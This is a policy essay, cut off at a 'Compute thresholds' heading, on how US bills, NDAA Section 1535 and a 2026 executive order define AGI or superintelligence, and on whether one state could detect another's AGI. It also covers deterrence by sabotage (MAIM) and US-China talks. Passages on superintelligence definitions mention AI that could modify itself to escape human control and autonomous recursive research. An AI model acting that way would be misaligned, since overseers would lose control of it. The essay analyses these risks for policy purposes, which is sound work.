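On July 31, 2025, Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota introduced S. 2604, a bill to create a Pentagon committee on AGI. The bill, *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (U.S. Senate, 2025), defines AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" and distinguishes them from narrow systems designed for specific tasks.

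"Most" causes the same problem here as in Google DeepMind's levels, and "potential" adds another. "Potential" could mean, as in those levels, that a system counts if it would match people in a test, even if nobody uses it. It could also mean that a system counts if it might become able to match people after more training or with better tools. Under the second reading, a half-trained model could count as AGI, and so could GPT-4 in 2023 if an official believed engineers could build good enough tools around it.

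The exclusion of narrow systems depends on what their developers designed them to do. A company could build a model to write software and then find that it also matched people on many other tasks, including in law and chemistry. The company's lawyers could still argue that the exclusion applied because the model was designed only to write software.

The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Section 1535, which became law on December 18, 2025, has much the same structure as the bill, but the changes all move away from treating AGI as a separate category. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text in its entry *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

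| | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the committee | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Subject | AGI | Advanced AI, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI |
| Definition of AGI | Potential to match or exceed people on most cognitive tasks | None |
| Strategy for adoption | Guardrails, goals and funding, including loans and purchase commitments | Guardrails, goals, funding, and ways for people to override AI |
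| Meetings | No set frequency | At least every three months |
| Report due | January 31, 2027 | January 31, 2027 |
| Expires | December 31, 2027 | December 31, 2027 |

Section 1535 defines only two terms, artificial intelligence and "innovation ecosystem". For artificial intelligence, it uses the definition in a 2018 defense law. It defines an innovation ecosystem as a regional network of companies, universities and government bodies, and uses the term only once elsewhere, in the list of who may sit on the committee. Rounds's bill had defined "innovation ecosystem" in the same words, right after its definition of AGI. Congress kept the definition of "innovation ecosystem" but dropped the more contentious one of AGI.

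Readers then have to supply their own definition of AGI. When lawmakers released the compromise text in December 2025, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used a definition from IBM, under which AGI can match or exceed people "across any task". That is much stricter than Rounds's "most cognitive tasks". A Pentagon official who relied on the news report would prepare for a more distant event than one who remembered the Senate bill.

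Lawyers have had trouble with the wording too. Two of the committee's duties concern "advanced or general purpose" AI, which covers today's chatbots. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) summarizes this phrase as "advanced AI or AGI". The difference matters in practice because the Pentagon already uses general-purpose models and can study their effects on its commanders now, but it can only speculate about AGI.

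### "More advanced than any existing"

The committee's first duty is to write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" advanced systems, including those that approach or achieve AGI. The section doesn't specify the date for determining which systems are "existing."

If the comparison is with systems that existed when the law took effect in December 2025, the policy clearly must cover GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and most of the frontier models released since. On this reading, the range of covered systems will keep growing and eventually include ordinary office software.

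If the comparison is instead with the systems that exist when an official reads the law, the threshold changes with each release. Astra was covered while it was still a plan, but once finished it became an existing system, and it cannot be more advanced than itself. The same reasoning excludes every other finished model. If Greg Brockman is right that Astra is AGI, the policy would not apply to it, even though the same sentence expressly includes systems that achieve AGI.

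Applying the phrase also requires ranking systems from less to more advanced, but one system can be better at some tasks and worse at others. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects as Astra, while Astra did better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it used OpenAI's own software.

The sentence still works as an instruction for a planning committee. Congress presumably wanted the Pentagon to think about the next generation of AI instead of writing another policy for the last one, and a threshold that moves as AI advances serves that purpose well. But the phrase would not work as a trigger, because a trigger needs a condition that some real system can meet.

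There is also a good case for leaving AGI undefined in a law like this. Standards that Congress writes into legislation can quickly become outdated and are then hard to change, as Basumallik and colleagues argue about the neighboring Section 1533, which requires the Pentagon to develop a framework for assessing its AI models. A committee that only studies AGI can work with several definitions at once, and it does little harm if it studies a system that turns out not to matter.

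Section 1533 also contains a definition that officials can apply without argument. It defines a "major" AI system as one with at least 500 users a year inside the department, excluding systems still in research or testing. Anyone with access to the login records can check that. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users, so the rule could miss the systems that most need assessing. A user count meets the tests of being observable and agreed, but does badly on the test of being linked to a danger.

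### What the steering committee must do

The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, chair the committee. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the military services, several under secretaries and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. Besides writing the policy on future systems, they have to:

- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from current frontier models to chips modeled on the brain;
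- assess how adversaries might use AI, including any pursuit of AGI;
- work out how advanced or general-purpose AI would affect commanders in the field;
- develop a strategy for adopting such AI, with ways for people to override it;
- analyze the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, including AGI, and develop options for defending against it.

All of this work is study, policy and planning. The committee doesn't have to decide whether any system is AGI, and such a decision wouldn't trigger any action. It doesn't have to propose a definition either, although its report would be a natural place for one.

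Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. In March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to him to request a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days. As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing whether Hegseth had set up the committee or whether it had met. They don't think this is necessarily concerning, because the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either step. No public sign of a meeting seems to have emerged since.

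Even a committee that started on time might meet only three or four times before its report was due. Section 1535 provides no dedicated staff or money, and the members already have some of the busiest jobs in the Pentagon. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the members will hand the work to subordinates, who might write a report that satisfies Congress but puts off the harder disagreements. The committee will continue for 11 months after the report, but the law's only specific requirement for that period is more meetings.

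Section 1535 names its committee's chairs precisely, as the sixth test requires, but that doesn't give them the time or staff to judge a new model. They would be poor judges of whether a trigger had been met unless Congress also funded people who could test models for them. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of certain milestones, and a similar rule in Section 1535 would have shown whether the committee existed.

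### Representative Harrigan's tiers

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed a much more detailed text for the fiscal 2027 NDAA. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief AI officer. It defines AGI as systems that match or exceed "human expert performance across a wide variety of domains". These domains include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear applications; cyber offense; model autonomy; persuasion; research and development; and self-improvement.

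This is the only official definition of AGI that a defense planner might have written from scratch. It doesn't mention music or floor plans, and nearly every item it lists would interest an intelligence agency. The items closely resemble the categories in AI companies' safety frameworks, which the amendment would also have the Pentagon review.

In this definition, "including" could introduce either a list of requirements or a list of examples. If a system has to match experts in every listed domain, one that excels at hacking but is poor at persuasion is not AGI. If the domains are only examples, a system might qualify through law, medicine and accounting without having any of the dangerous capabilities listed. Two of the domains also have no obvious human experts to compare with. Nobody is an expert in model autonomy, which concerns how long an AI system can operate without help, and a person's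 self-improvement is hardly comparable to a program rewriting its own code.

The amendment's more original idea is a separate duty for the chief AI officer to develop and maintain "tiers" of AGI for internal use. The tiers would guide what intelligence agencies collect, what the Pentagon buys and how it competes with rivals. They would emphasize the abilities that matter most for national security, which are close to those listed in the definition, with strategic deception and military research added.

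Intelligence collection, for example, might be tied to tiers of capability. At the first tier, a foreign laboratory's model could help a trained operator find flaws in software, and analysts would start tracking the laboratory's staff and computers. At the second, the model could carry out a whole attack without an operator, and analysts would report weekly. Moving up a tier would justify the change in collection, unlike moving up one of Google DeepMind's levels.

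But these are tiers of AGI, which the amendment defines as expert performance across a wide variety of domains. Under a strict reading, a foreign system that was superhuman at hacking but poor at everything else would not belong to any tier. The chief AI officer could probably include such a system anyway, because the tiers are the department's internal definitions, but it would be simpler to call them tiers of dangerous capability instead of tiers of AGI.

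Keeping the tiers internal would make it harder for a rival or a company to aim just below a threshold. It would also prevent outsiders from checking whether the Pentagon had set the thresholds sensibly or changed them later.

Several of the amendment's other duties go beyond study. The chief AI officer would set up a cell of analysts to continuously monitor progress toward AGI in China and other adversaries, with at least one classified assessment of their military AI each year. He would run a classified program to develop countermeasures. He would also plan how to stop dangerous systems from spreading, possibly with methods from the Energy Department's rules on Restricted Data, the nuclear weapons information that US law treats as secret from the moment anyone creates it. That plan would require another definition, of systems with "critical capabilities" that would pose a grave threat if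 an adversary stole them.

Harrigan was more cautious about the Commission's idea of a government AGI project. The Pentagon would only "assess the value" of a centralized, highly secure project, including who would command it and how to keep spies out.

The proposal is not law. Harrigan submitted it to the House Rules Committee, which decides what amendments members may vote on, and it is unclear whether the proposal got any further. When Basumallik and colleagues wrote in July, lawmakers were still negotiating the fiscal 2027 act. Their summary of the draft versions mentions provisions on autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities, but no AGI initiative. Until Congress enacts something else, drafters have to build on Section 1535.

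### Two bills about superintelligence

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which defines superintelligence. Under the definition, a system must operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad goals, match or exceed people across most domains or tasks, and have at least the potential to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. A system that could easily be modified to meet all three conditions also qualifies.

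The second condition is nearly the same as Rounds's definition of AGI. Under this bill, a system that matches people at most tasks, works alone and can alter its own code would be "superintelligence". The Commission's *AGI* has to outperform the sharpest human minds at everything. The bill's "superintelligence" can therefore be less capable than the Commission's AGI, which reverses the ordinary use of the terms.

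The bill would require developers of the largest models to take part in an Energy Department testing program before releasing them. That duty depends on how much computation went into a model, not on whether it is superintelligent. The definition of superintelligence matters for a different provision, which would have the department draw up options for oversight, possibly including nationalization, in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. None of these texts comes closer to a trigger based on general intelligence, but this provision only calls for options, and "likely to arise" leaves the timing entirely to judgment.

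In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a tougher bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In early December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Sanders had declared AI a national emergency and called on Congress to act.

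If superintelligence is as dangerous as Sanders fears, a ban that applies only once somebody has built it is useless, so the law has to prohibit something earlier, such as the precursor traits. But weaker systems are likely to have such traits too. Suppose one trait were the ability to work for days without supervision. Claude Fable 5.2 already does that on engineering projects for paying customers.

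The magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalize today's AI. Supporters may not see this as much of an objection, since the bill would pause advanced AI anyway, but it is a serious problem for anybody who wants to use the list for another purpose. An overly broad ban costs companies money and inconveniences users. If the same list were the condition for sabotaging a foreign laboratory, it would already have justified attacks on several of them.

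### "Super intelligence" as a name for all AI

Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump had suggested the name at the United Nations and then put it to a vote on his social media account, where 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes favored it over "superior intelligence", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any setting where the order applies, according to operative text quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

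The executive order renames AI "Super Intelligence" (SI). *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that SI has the meaning that the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act already gives to AI, and that existing statutes, regulations and contracts stay as they are. That definition, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, very broadly covers any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set, which includes a spam filter.

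The President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a legal definition. Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that the proposal also had to address possible changes to the references to AI in existing statutes. The deadline was November 28, but Giella's December 6 article still gave the borrowed definition.

Agencies have mostly complied, but unevenly. Giella found that a State Department web page on AI supply chains calls the program a flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. The Pentagon has renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office", but the office's mission is the same and existing programs continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that some experts consider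 the new term more aspirational than accurate.

The new name makes triggers harder to draft. Suppose a law requires the President to convene the National Security Council if a foreign military deploys superintelligence. An intelligence analyst following the order might accurately report that a foreign army had deployed Super Intelligence to schedule truck repairs. Officials would not convene the council over that, but in a less obvious case they would have to work out which meaning the analyst intended.

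The steering committee's report could run into this problem within weeks. The order does not change the wording of Section 1535, which is a statute, but it does cover reports. If the report's writers replace every "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", "artificial general intelligence" will remain, because "general" separates the two words. The report would then discuss "advanced Super Intelligence systems that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". That makes sense in the order's vocabulary, where AGI is one kind of SI. To other readers, it would look as though the Pentagon thought superintelligence came before AGI.

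Congress may not adopt the change. Representative Ted Lieu of California said in early December that from next year Congress would use SI only for a frontier language model that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super intelligence." If he is right, the two branches will use the same term for very different things.

A drafter can avoid most of this by defining the term in the statute and adding that the definition applies whatever name the government uses. Governor Gavin Newsom of California did something similar the day after Trump's order. His order keeps state agencies using "artificial intelligence" "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology" from the federal government.

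### One model under eight wordings

GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case because OpenAI's president thinks it may be AGI. The third column of the table shows what would happen under each text if a system met its definition.

| Wording | Does Astra fit? | What the text orders |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission (2024): AGI | No | A program to build it |
| S. 2604 (2025): AGI | Arguably, depending on "potential" and "most" | Study |
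| Section 1535 (law): AGI | No fixed answer, because the term has no definition | Study and policy |
| Section 1535 (law): "more advanced than any existing" | Yes, counting from December 2025; no, counting from today | A policy for evaluating and adopting such systems |
| Harrigan amendment (2026): AGI | Strong in cyber offense, uncertain in the other domains | Study, monitoring and countermeasures |
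| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025): superintelligence | Uncertain, mainly because of the condition on self-modification | Options for oversight |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Probably not superintelligence, but perhaps a banned precursor | Prohibition |
| Executive Order 14434 (in force): Super Intelligence | Yes | A change of name |

The Commission's definition is the one Astra most clearly fails to meet. It requires a system to surpass the sharpest minds at every task, and Astra still fails most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

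Under Rounds's definition, two people could accept the same test results and still disagree about whether Astra qualifies as AGI. One could cite its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's software and argue that Astra has the potential to match people at most things, given the right tools. The other could cite the freelance projects and reply that a system with that potential would have shown it.

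OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra's cybersecurity abilities is good evidence for one item on Harrigan's list. Neither that rating nor the tests of office work and games provide evidence about its abilities in nuclear weapons or persuasion. To decide whether Astra was AGI in Harrigan's sense, the Pentagon would need to compare it with human experts in each field separately, and some of those comparisons would be classified. This would take a lot of work, but the individual results would be useful even if nobody combined them into a verdict on AGI.

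If Astra fits their wording, the two texts now in force require less than the proposed measures would. Section 1535 leads to a report, and the executive order changes a word in that report. Stronger measures, such as Sanders's ban, are only proposals. The government's security review of new models before release is voluntary for companies, Fortune (2026) reported.

Even when the texts order action, that action mostly does not depend on AGI arriving. The Commission's program to build AGI and Harrigan's cell to monitor for it would both start once Congress approved them. The Sanders bill would set a limit that developers must not cross, much like the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Only the Hawley-Blumenthal provision on nationalization addresses what to do when superintelligence seems near, and it goes no further than listing options.

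If a company announced that it had built AGI and every expert agreed, the steering committee's duties to Congress and their deadlines would stay the same under the current Section 1535. To make the section a trigger, Congress would have to define AGI, require the co-chairs to find whether a system meets the definition, and specify what action follows from that finding. It would also have to give the co-chairs a way to learn about systems in other countries.

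## Whether one state could tell that another has AGI

A definition of AGI is hardest to use as a trigger for action against a rival state, because the officials deciding whether to act cannot test the rival's system. American analysts would have to infer its abilities from what they could observe, steal or intercept.

### What outsiders can see

Some parts of an AI program are hard to hide. A large data center draws as much power as a small city and needs rows of cooling equipment. Analysts can also follow chip sales, job advertisements and the careers of well-known researchers. If a company releases a model, they can test it themselves.

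An unreleased model leaves far less trace. A satellite can't photograph a better training algorithm, the results of an internal test, or a model that only the company's own staff use. Even invited inspectors may be unable to share what they find, as when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that states can count each other's nuclear missiles, whereas progress in AI is mostly in datasets, private code and private computing clusters.

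The United States has already missed one advance of this kind. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American counterparts, partly because of better algorithms. Senior officials from two administrations said it had surprised them, according to Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The United States learned of the model when DeepSeek published it, but a military laboratory would have kept it secret.

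### Estimating a data center from its roof

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers, a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains the method, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a history of each building.

| Question | Evidence | Answer |
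|---|---|---|
| Which buildings hold AI chips? | Amount of cooling equipment | Four finished buildings; a third zone has too little cooling |
| How much power can they use? | Type, size and number of cooling units | 286 megawatts |
| Which are running? | Water vapor, blurred fans, parked cars | Three of the four, using 170 megawatts |
| Which chips are inside? | Huawei's estimated sales, assuming four months from sale to use | About 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips |
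| How powerful are they? | Huawei's disclosures | Equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips |

Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest AI data center in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye give a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2 if their figure for Colossus 2 is exactly right. Analysts measured something they could observe and converted it with assumed constants, as they did to estimate Soviet bomb yields under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

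This is impressive work from public sources, and it gives early notice. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, 20 months before the first building was running. The estimate also puts an upper bound on how many copies of a model the site could run at once, which matters if the worry is a workforce of a million artificial programmers.

Horinger's computing capacity is very weak evidence of how capable any AI model running there would be. If Horinger used its chips as efficiently as Colossus 2, it could train the same model in 14 times the time, so a one-week training run would take about three months. Its capacity also roughly equals that of the world's largest site in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's record of the largest sites, and developers have since learned a great deal about getting more from the same chips.

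The heat from a cooling tower doesn't show what the chips are doing. They could be training a frontier model, answering customers' questions or recommending videos. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing capacity probably doesn't go to frontier AI. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like the customer checks banks carry out. Horinger had taken only about 11 percent of Huawei's 910C chips by August, so a secret project could be using some of the others.

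A trigger set for when a Chinese site reached half the capacity of the largest American one would be fairly easy to observe, but it would show only that China had built a large site, not that it had AGI. The trigger could also lapse without any change in China, because the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months. A Chinese site that stayed the same size would fall from 50 percent of the record to 25 percent in that time.

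### How much an alarm is worth

Analysts would probably combine several weak signs into one warning. Suppose an agency's warning goes off when researchers at a rival state's laboratory stop publishing and the laboratory's power use jumps. The warning goes off 80 percent of the time when the rival has AGI and 20 percent of the time when it does not. Before any warning, the agency thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the rival has AGI.

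In 1,000 such situations, the rival would have crossed the line in 100, and the indicator would fire in 80 of them. It would also fire in 180 of the other 900. Only 80 of the 260 alarms would be real:

chance that the alarm is real = 80 / (80 + 180) = 31%

If the indicator is "80 percent accurate", an alarm means an 80 percent chance of AGI only when the starting estimate was 50 percent. With a starting estimate of 1 percent, the same alarm means a chance of about 4 percent. An official who heard the accuracy figure might easily mistake it for the chance of AGI.

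The starting estimate of whether another state has AGI depends heavily on the definition, so two analysts could agree about every satellite image and still give the president opposite advice. An analyst who, like Blaise Agüera y Arcas, counts early language models as AGI would put the probability that China has AGI near 100 percent, since China has had such models for years. An analyst who used the US-China Commission's definition, which requires AI to beat the sharpest human minds at everything, would put it near zero.

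If a second, independent indicator of the same quality also fired, the chance would rise from 31 to 64 percent. But a jump in power use and a jump in chip purchases often have the same innocent cause, such as a new cloud service, and then the second alarm adds little. To reach 90 percent with one indicator, the agency would have to cut its false alarm rate from 20 percent to just under 1 percent without missing more real cases.

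Nobody knows the true rates either, because no agency has a set of confirmed foreign AGI projects on which to test an indicator. The 80 and 20 percent in the example would in practice be guesses. Seismologists, by contrast, could calibrate their formulas against explosions of known yield.

A 31 percent chance may still be enough for some actions. Acting on every alarm produces 180 mistakes for every 80 correct responses. If the action always works, this policy is worthwhile only when ignoring a real case does more than 2.25 times as much harm as acting on a false one. Extra satellite coverage easily meets that condition. Sabotage might also meet it for anyone who believes that a rival with AGI would dominate the world permanently, because almost any risk looks small by comparison. The calculation doesn't test that belief, but it shows that the case for sabotage depends mainly on what AGI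 would do, because the evidence that a rival has it will usually be weak.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known proposal for action against a rival's AI. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

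A rival that succeeds in its AI project may be able to disarm everyone else, and one that loses control of its system puts everyone in danger. Other states therefore have a reason to act before the project is finished, and knowing this should deter any state from attempting one. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that this deterrence will become the default as governments recognize the danger.

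Sabotage would begin with covert interference in training runs and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers and finally to wider hostilities. The steps are meant to give the target a chance to back down. The proposal also recommends inspections, talks about red lines, and building data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

A drafter would have to turn this into a condition that an intelligence officer could report on. Hendrycks and his co-authors have offered several:

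| Possible condition | What an official would have to establish |
|---|---|
| An "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" | The rival's intentions |
| A "destabilizing" AI project | The project's future effect on the balance of power |
| Expert-level virology or highly sophisticated cyberattack | The results of tests on a foreign model |
| An "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development | Whether people still do any of the research |

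*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives AGI as an example of a "vacuous" threshold that would not effectively shape a rival's expectations. Hendrycks published his ten-domain definition of AGI about a month later. The two positions are compatible, because a score that helps researchers with access to a model may be of no use to a government that lacks access.

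Recursion is the clearest of the four conditions and has an obvious link to the danger. If thousands of AI systems were designing their successors with no human help, a small lead could become a very large one. But a laboratory could keep one employee to approve each experiment with a click, and then claim that its research was not "fully" autonomous. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from an institute that wants to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI, compares this to "salami slicing", in which a state advances by steps that are each too small to justify a response. A data center engaged in recursion would also look much the same from above as one serving customers.

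### The critics and the replies

RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr published one of the fullest critiques. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, summarizes its main points:

- Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible.
- Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking.
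- A state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could prevent the attack, so the threat might encourage it to hurry.
- Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

They also argued that a state loses little by defying the threat. If it stops its project, it won't have superintelligence, and if it continues and is sabotaged, the result is about the same.

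Arnold focuses on what each side can observe. In his example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. The opposite error would be to miss a powerful new model design. He adds that work spread over many laboratories is harder to follow, and that a spy who is monitoring a project can look the same as one who is stealing it. Rapid progress would make these problems worse, because a breakthrough might take effect before anyone had confirmed it.

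Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that governments will spy on one another and prepare attacks anyway, so agreed steps are better than improvised ones. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that sabotage can work without stopping a project completely, since it could slow the project, force the rival to spend money on protection, and make riskier methods less attractive.

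Sabotage would probably only slow a rival's progress. *Refining MAIM* reports that in tabletop exercises, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other and both kept advancing, but more slowly, though the sample was small. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is more sympathetic to deterrence, also describes a permanent halt to AI progress through sabotage as implausible. It warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain. In the earlier calculation, sabotage that worked half the time would have to prevent at least 4.5 times as much harm as a mistaken attack caused, instead of 2.25 times.

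Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. They note that American generals have suggested a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but haven't said how destructive, and that no rival has tested the limit. They also point out that ordinary laws use vague terms.

The cyberattack example is not enough to support the argument. If a power grid collapses, both governments know that something has happened, and they are unsure how much damage is too much. With recursion, the attacking government may be wrong about whether anything has happened at all, and a state can't easily avoid punishment for something its rival only imagines it is doing.

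Inspections could show whether a state has AGI, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain them. *Refining MAIM* objects that this is circular, because the threat depends on states being able to detect when a limit has been crossed, which they can't do until they have inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary espionage, which they think is effective because security at most laboratories is lax. Evidence from espionage may be enough for a first warning, but it is a poor basis for deciding to bomb a data center.

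Mazarr now proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, while improving their intelligence and making their own infrastructure harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience. A government that could survive being wrong about a rival for a few months would have less reason to act on a 31 percent chance.

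### Whether Washington and Beijing could agree on a line

The two governments would first need to know that they meant the same thing by "AGI". The usual Chinese term is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two can mean "general" or "general-purpose". The term can therefore refer to a system that matches people at most mental work or to the kind of chatbot people already have on their phones.

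The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either "general-purpose AI" or "AGI", and both uses are common. Chinese commentary on the European Union's AI Act uses it for the "general-purpose AI models" that the act regulates, which include today's language models. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which works toward AGI, has the same six characters in its Chinese name. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to developing 通用人工智能. An analyst who translates that as "AGI" will report that China's leaders have endorsed a race to AGI, while one who translates it as "general-purpose AI" will report support for the software industry. English has a similar problem, as the lawyers' summary of Section 1535 showed.

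If an agreement relied on this term, its Chinese text could restrict ordinary chatbots while its English text restricted a hypothetical system. Negotiators could avoid this by listing, in both languages, the abilities they meant, but they would then be negotiating about those abilities instead of AGI.

The 2026 talks did not get that far. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times that year. They discussed AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September the two governments held their first AI dialogue (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*), and Xi then visited Washington. He urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times 2026, *‘Under human control’*). Mills (2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*) found only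 one concrete result on AI, an agreement to continue the dialogue and discuss a way of notifying each other about incidents.

At their November 19 meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but did not go into a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

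Bessent's wording leaves the scope of the understanding between Trump and Xi unclear. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The understanding covers software that armies use now if SI has the meaning in Trump's executive order, but it covers nothing that exists if Chinese officials took SI to mean superintelligence. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

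The understanding restricts what armies do with AI, so unlike a threshold set at AGI, it doesn't require the two governments to agree on how intelligent a system is. But neither government could easily check whether the other's officers had made a decision themselves or had just approved what the software recommended. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection, say that AI lies in an arms control "dead zone" because military and civilian systems are so similar that inspectors would have to see both states' military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military systems recognizable.

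### A crisis over AGI that nobody has built

A false belief that a rival has AGI could be as dangerous as the rival actually having it. James Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI is unlikely to make a nuclear first strike safe, because the attacker could never test the plan and the defender could use decoys and other ways of delivering its weapons. Mueller points out that this may not help if leaders believe otherwise. Miles Brundage warns that a state that thinks its rival is about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent may feel it has to strike first.

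A trigger for sabotage could strengthen each side's fear of being attacked. Arnold describes how each might reason: if the rival thinks we are close to AGI, it will attack, so we should attack first. Under that logic, even a mistaken American finding that China had AGI would alarm Beijing, because Chinese officials would know that American law called for sabotage in response.

Kreps thinks that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI, and that faster development could be safer if governments could follow one another's progress. She assumes they could see test results, training scale or similar signs. Horinger shows that outsiders can estimate some of these, but those visible by satellite are the least informative about capability. Brundage objects to the speed itself, since companies in a hurry already cut corners on safety. If he is right, faster development would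 cause more accidents, which governments could misread.

So far, talk of AGI has not caused a crisis between states. About three weeks after Greg Brockman said that AGI had arrived, Xi was in Washington for a state dinner that Stan expected OpenAI's chief executive to attend. Beijing may have disbelieved the claim or thought it unimportant. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't expect a sudden moment of strategic defeat. A secret intelligence finding could have a very different effect from a company's sales pitch, especially if it leaked.

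A drafter could require that any finding about foreign AGI stay classified, which would reduce the risk of panic. But MAIM works only if rivals know what will provoke an attack. A government can keep its evidence secret, but it would have to publish the condition for an attack in words that officials in Beijing would interpret the same way.

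## Triggers that do not depend on AGI

A government could also write a trigger that doesn't mention AGI. Laws and company policies already use triggers based on the computation used to train a model, a single dangerous ability, the pace of AI research, and accidents. Every definition of AGI so far has failed some of the six tests, but that justifies dropping AGI only if the alternatives do better.

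### Compute thresholds

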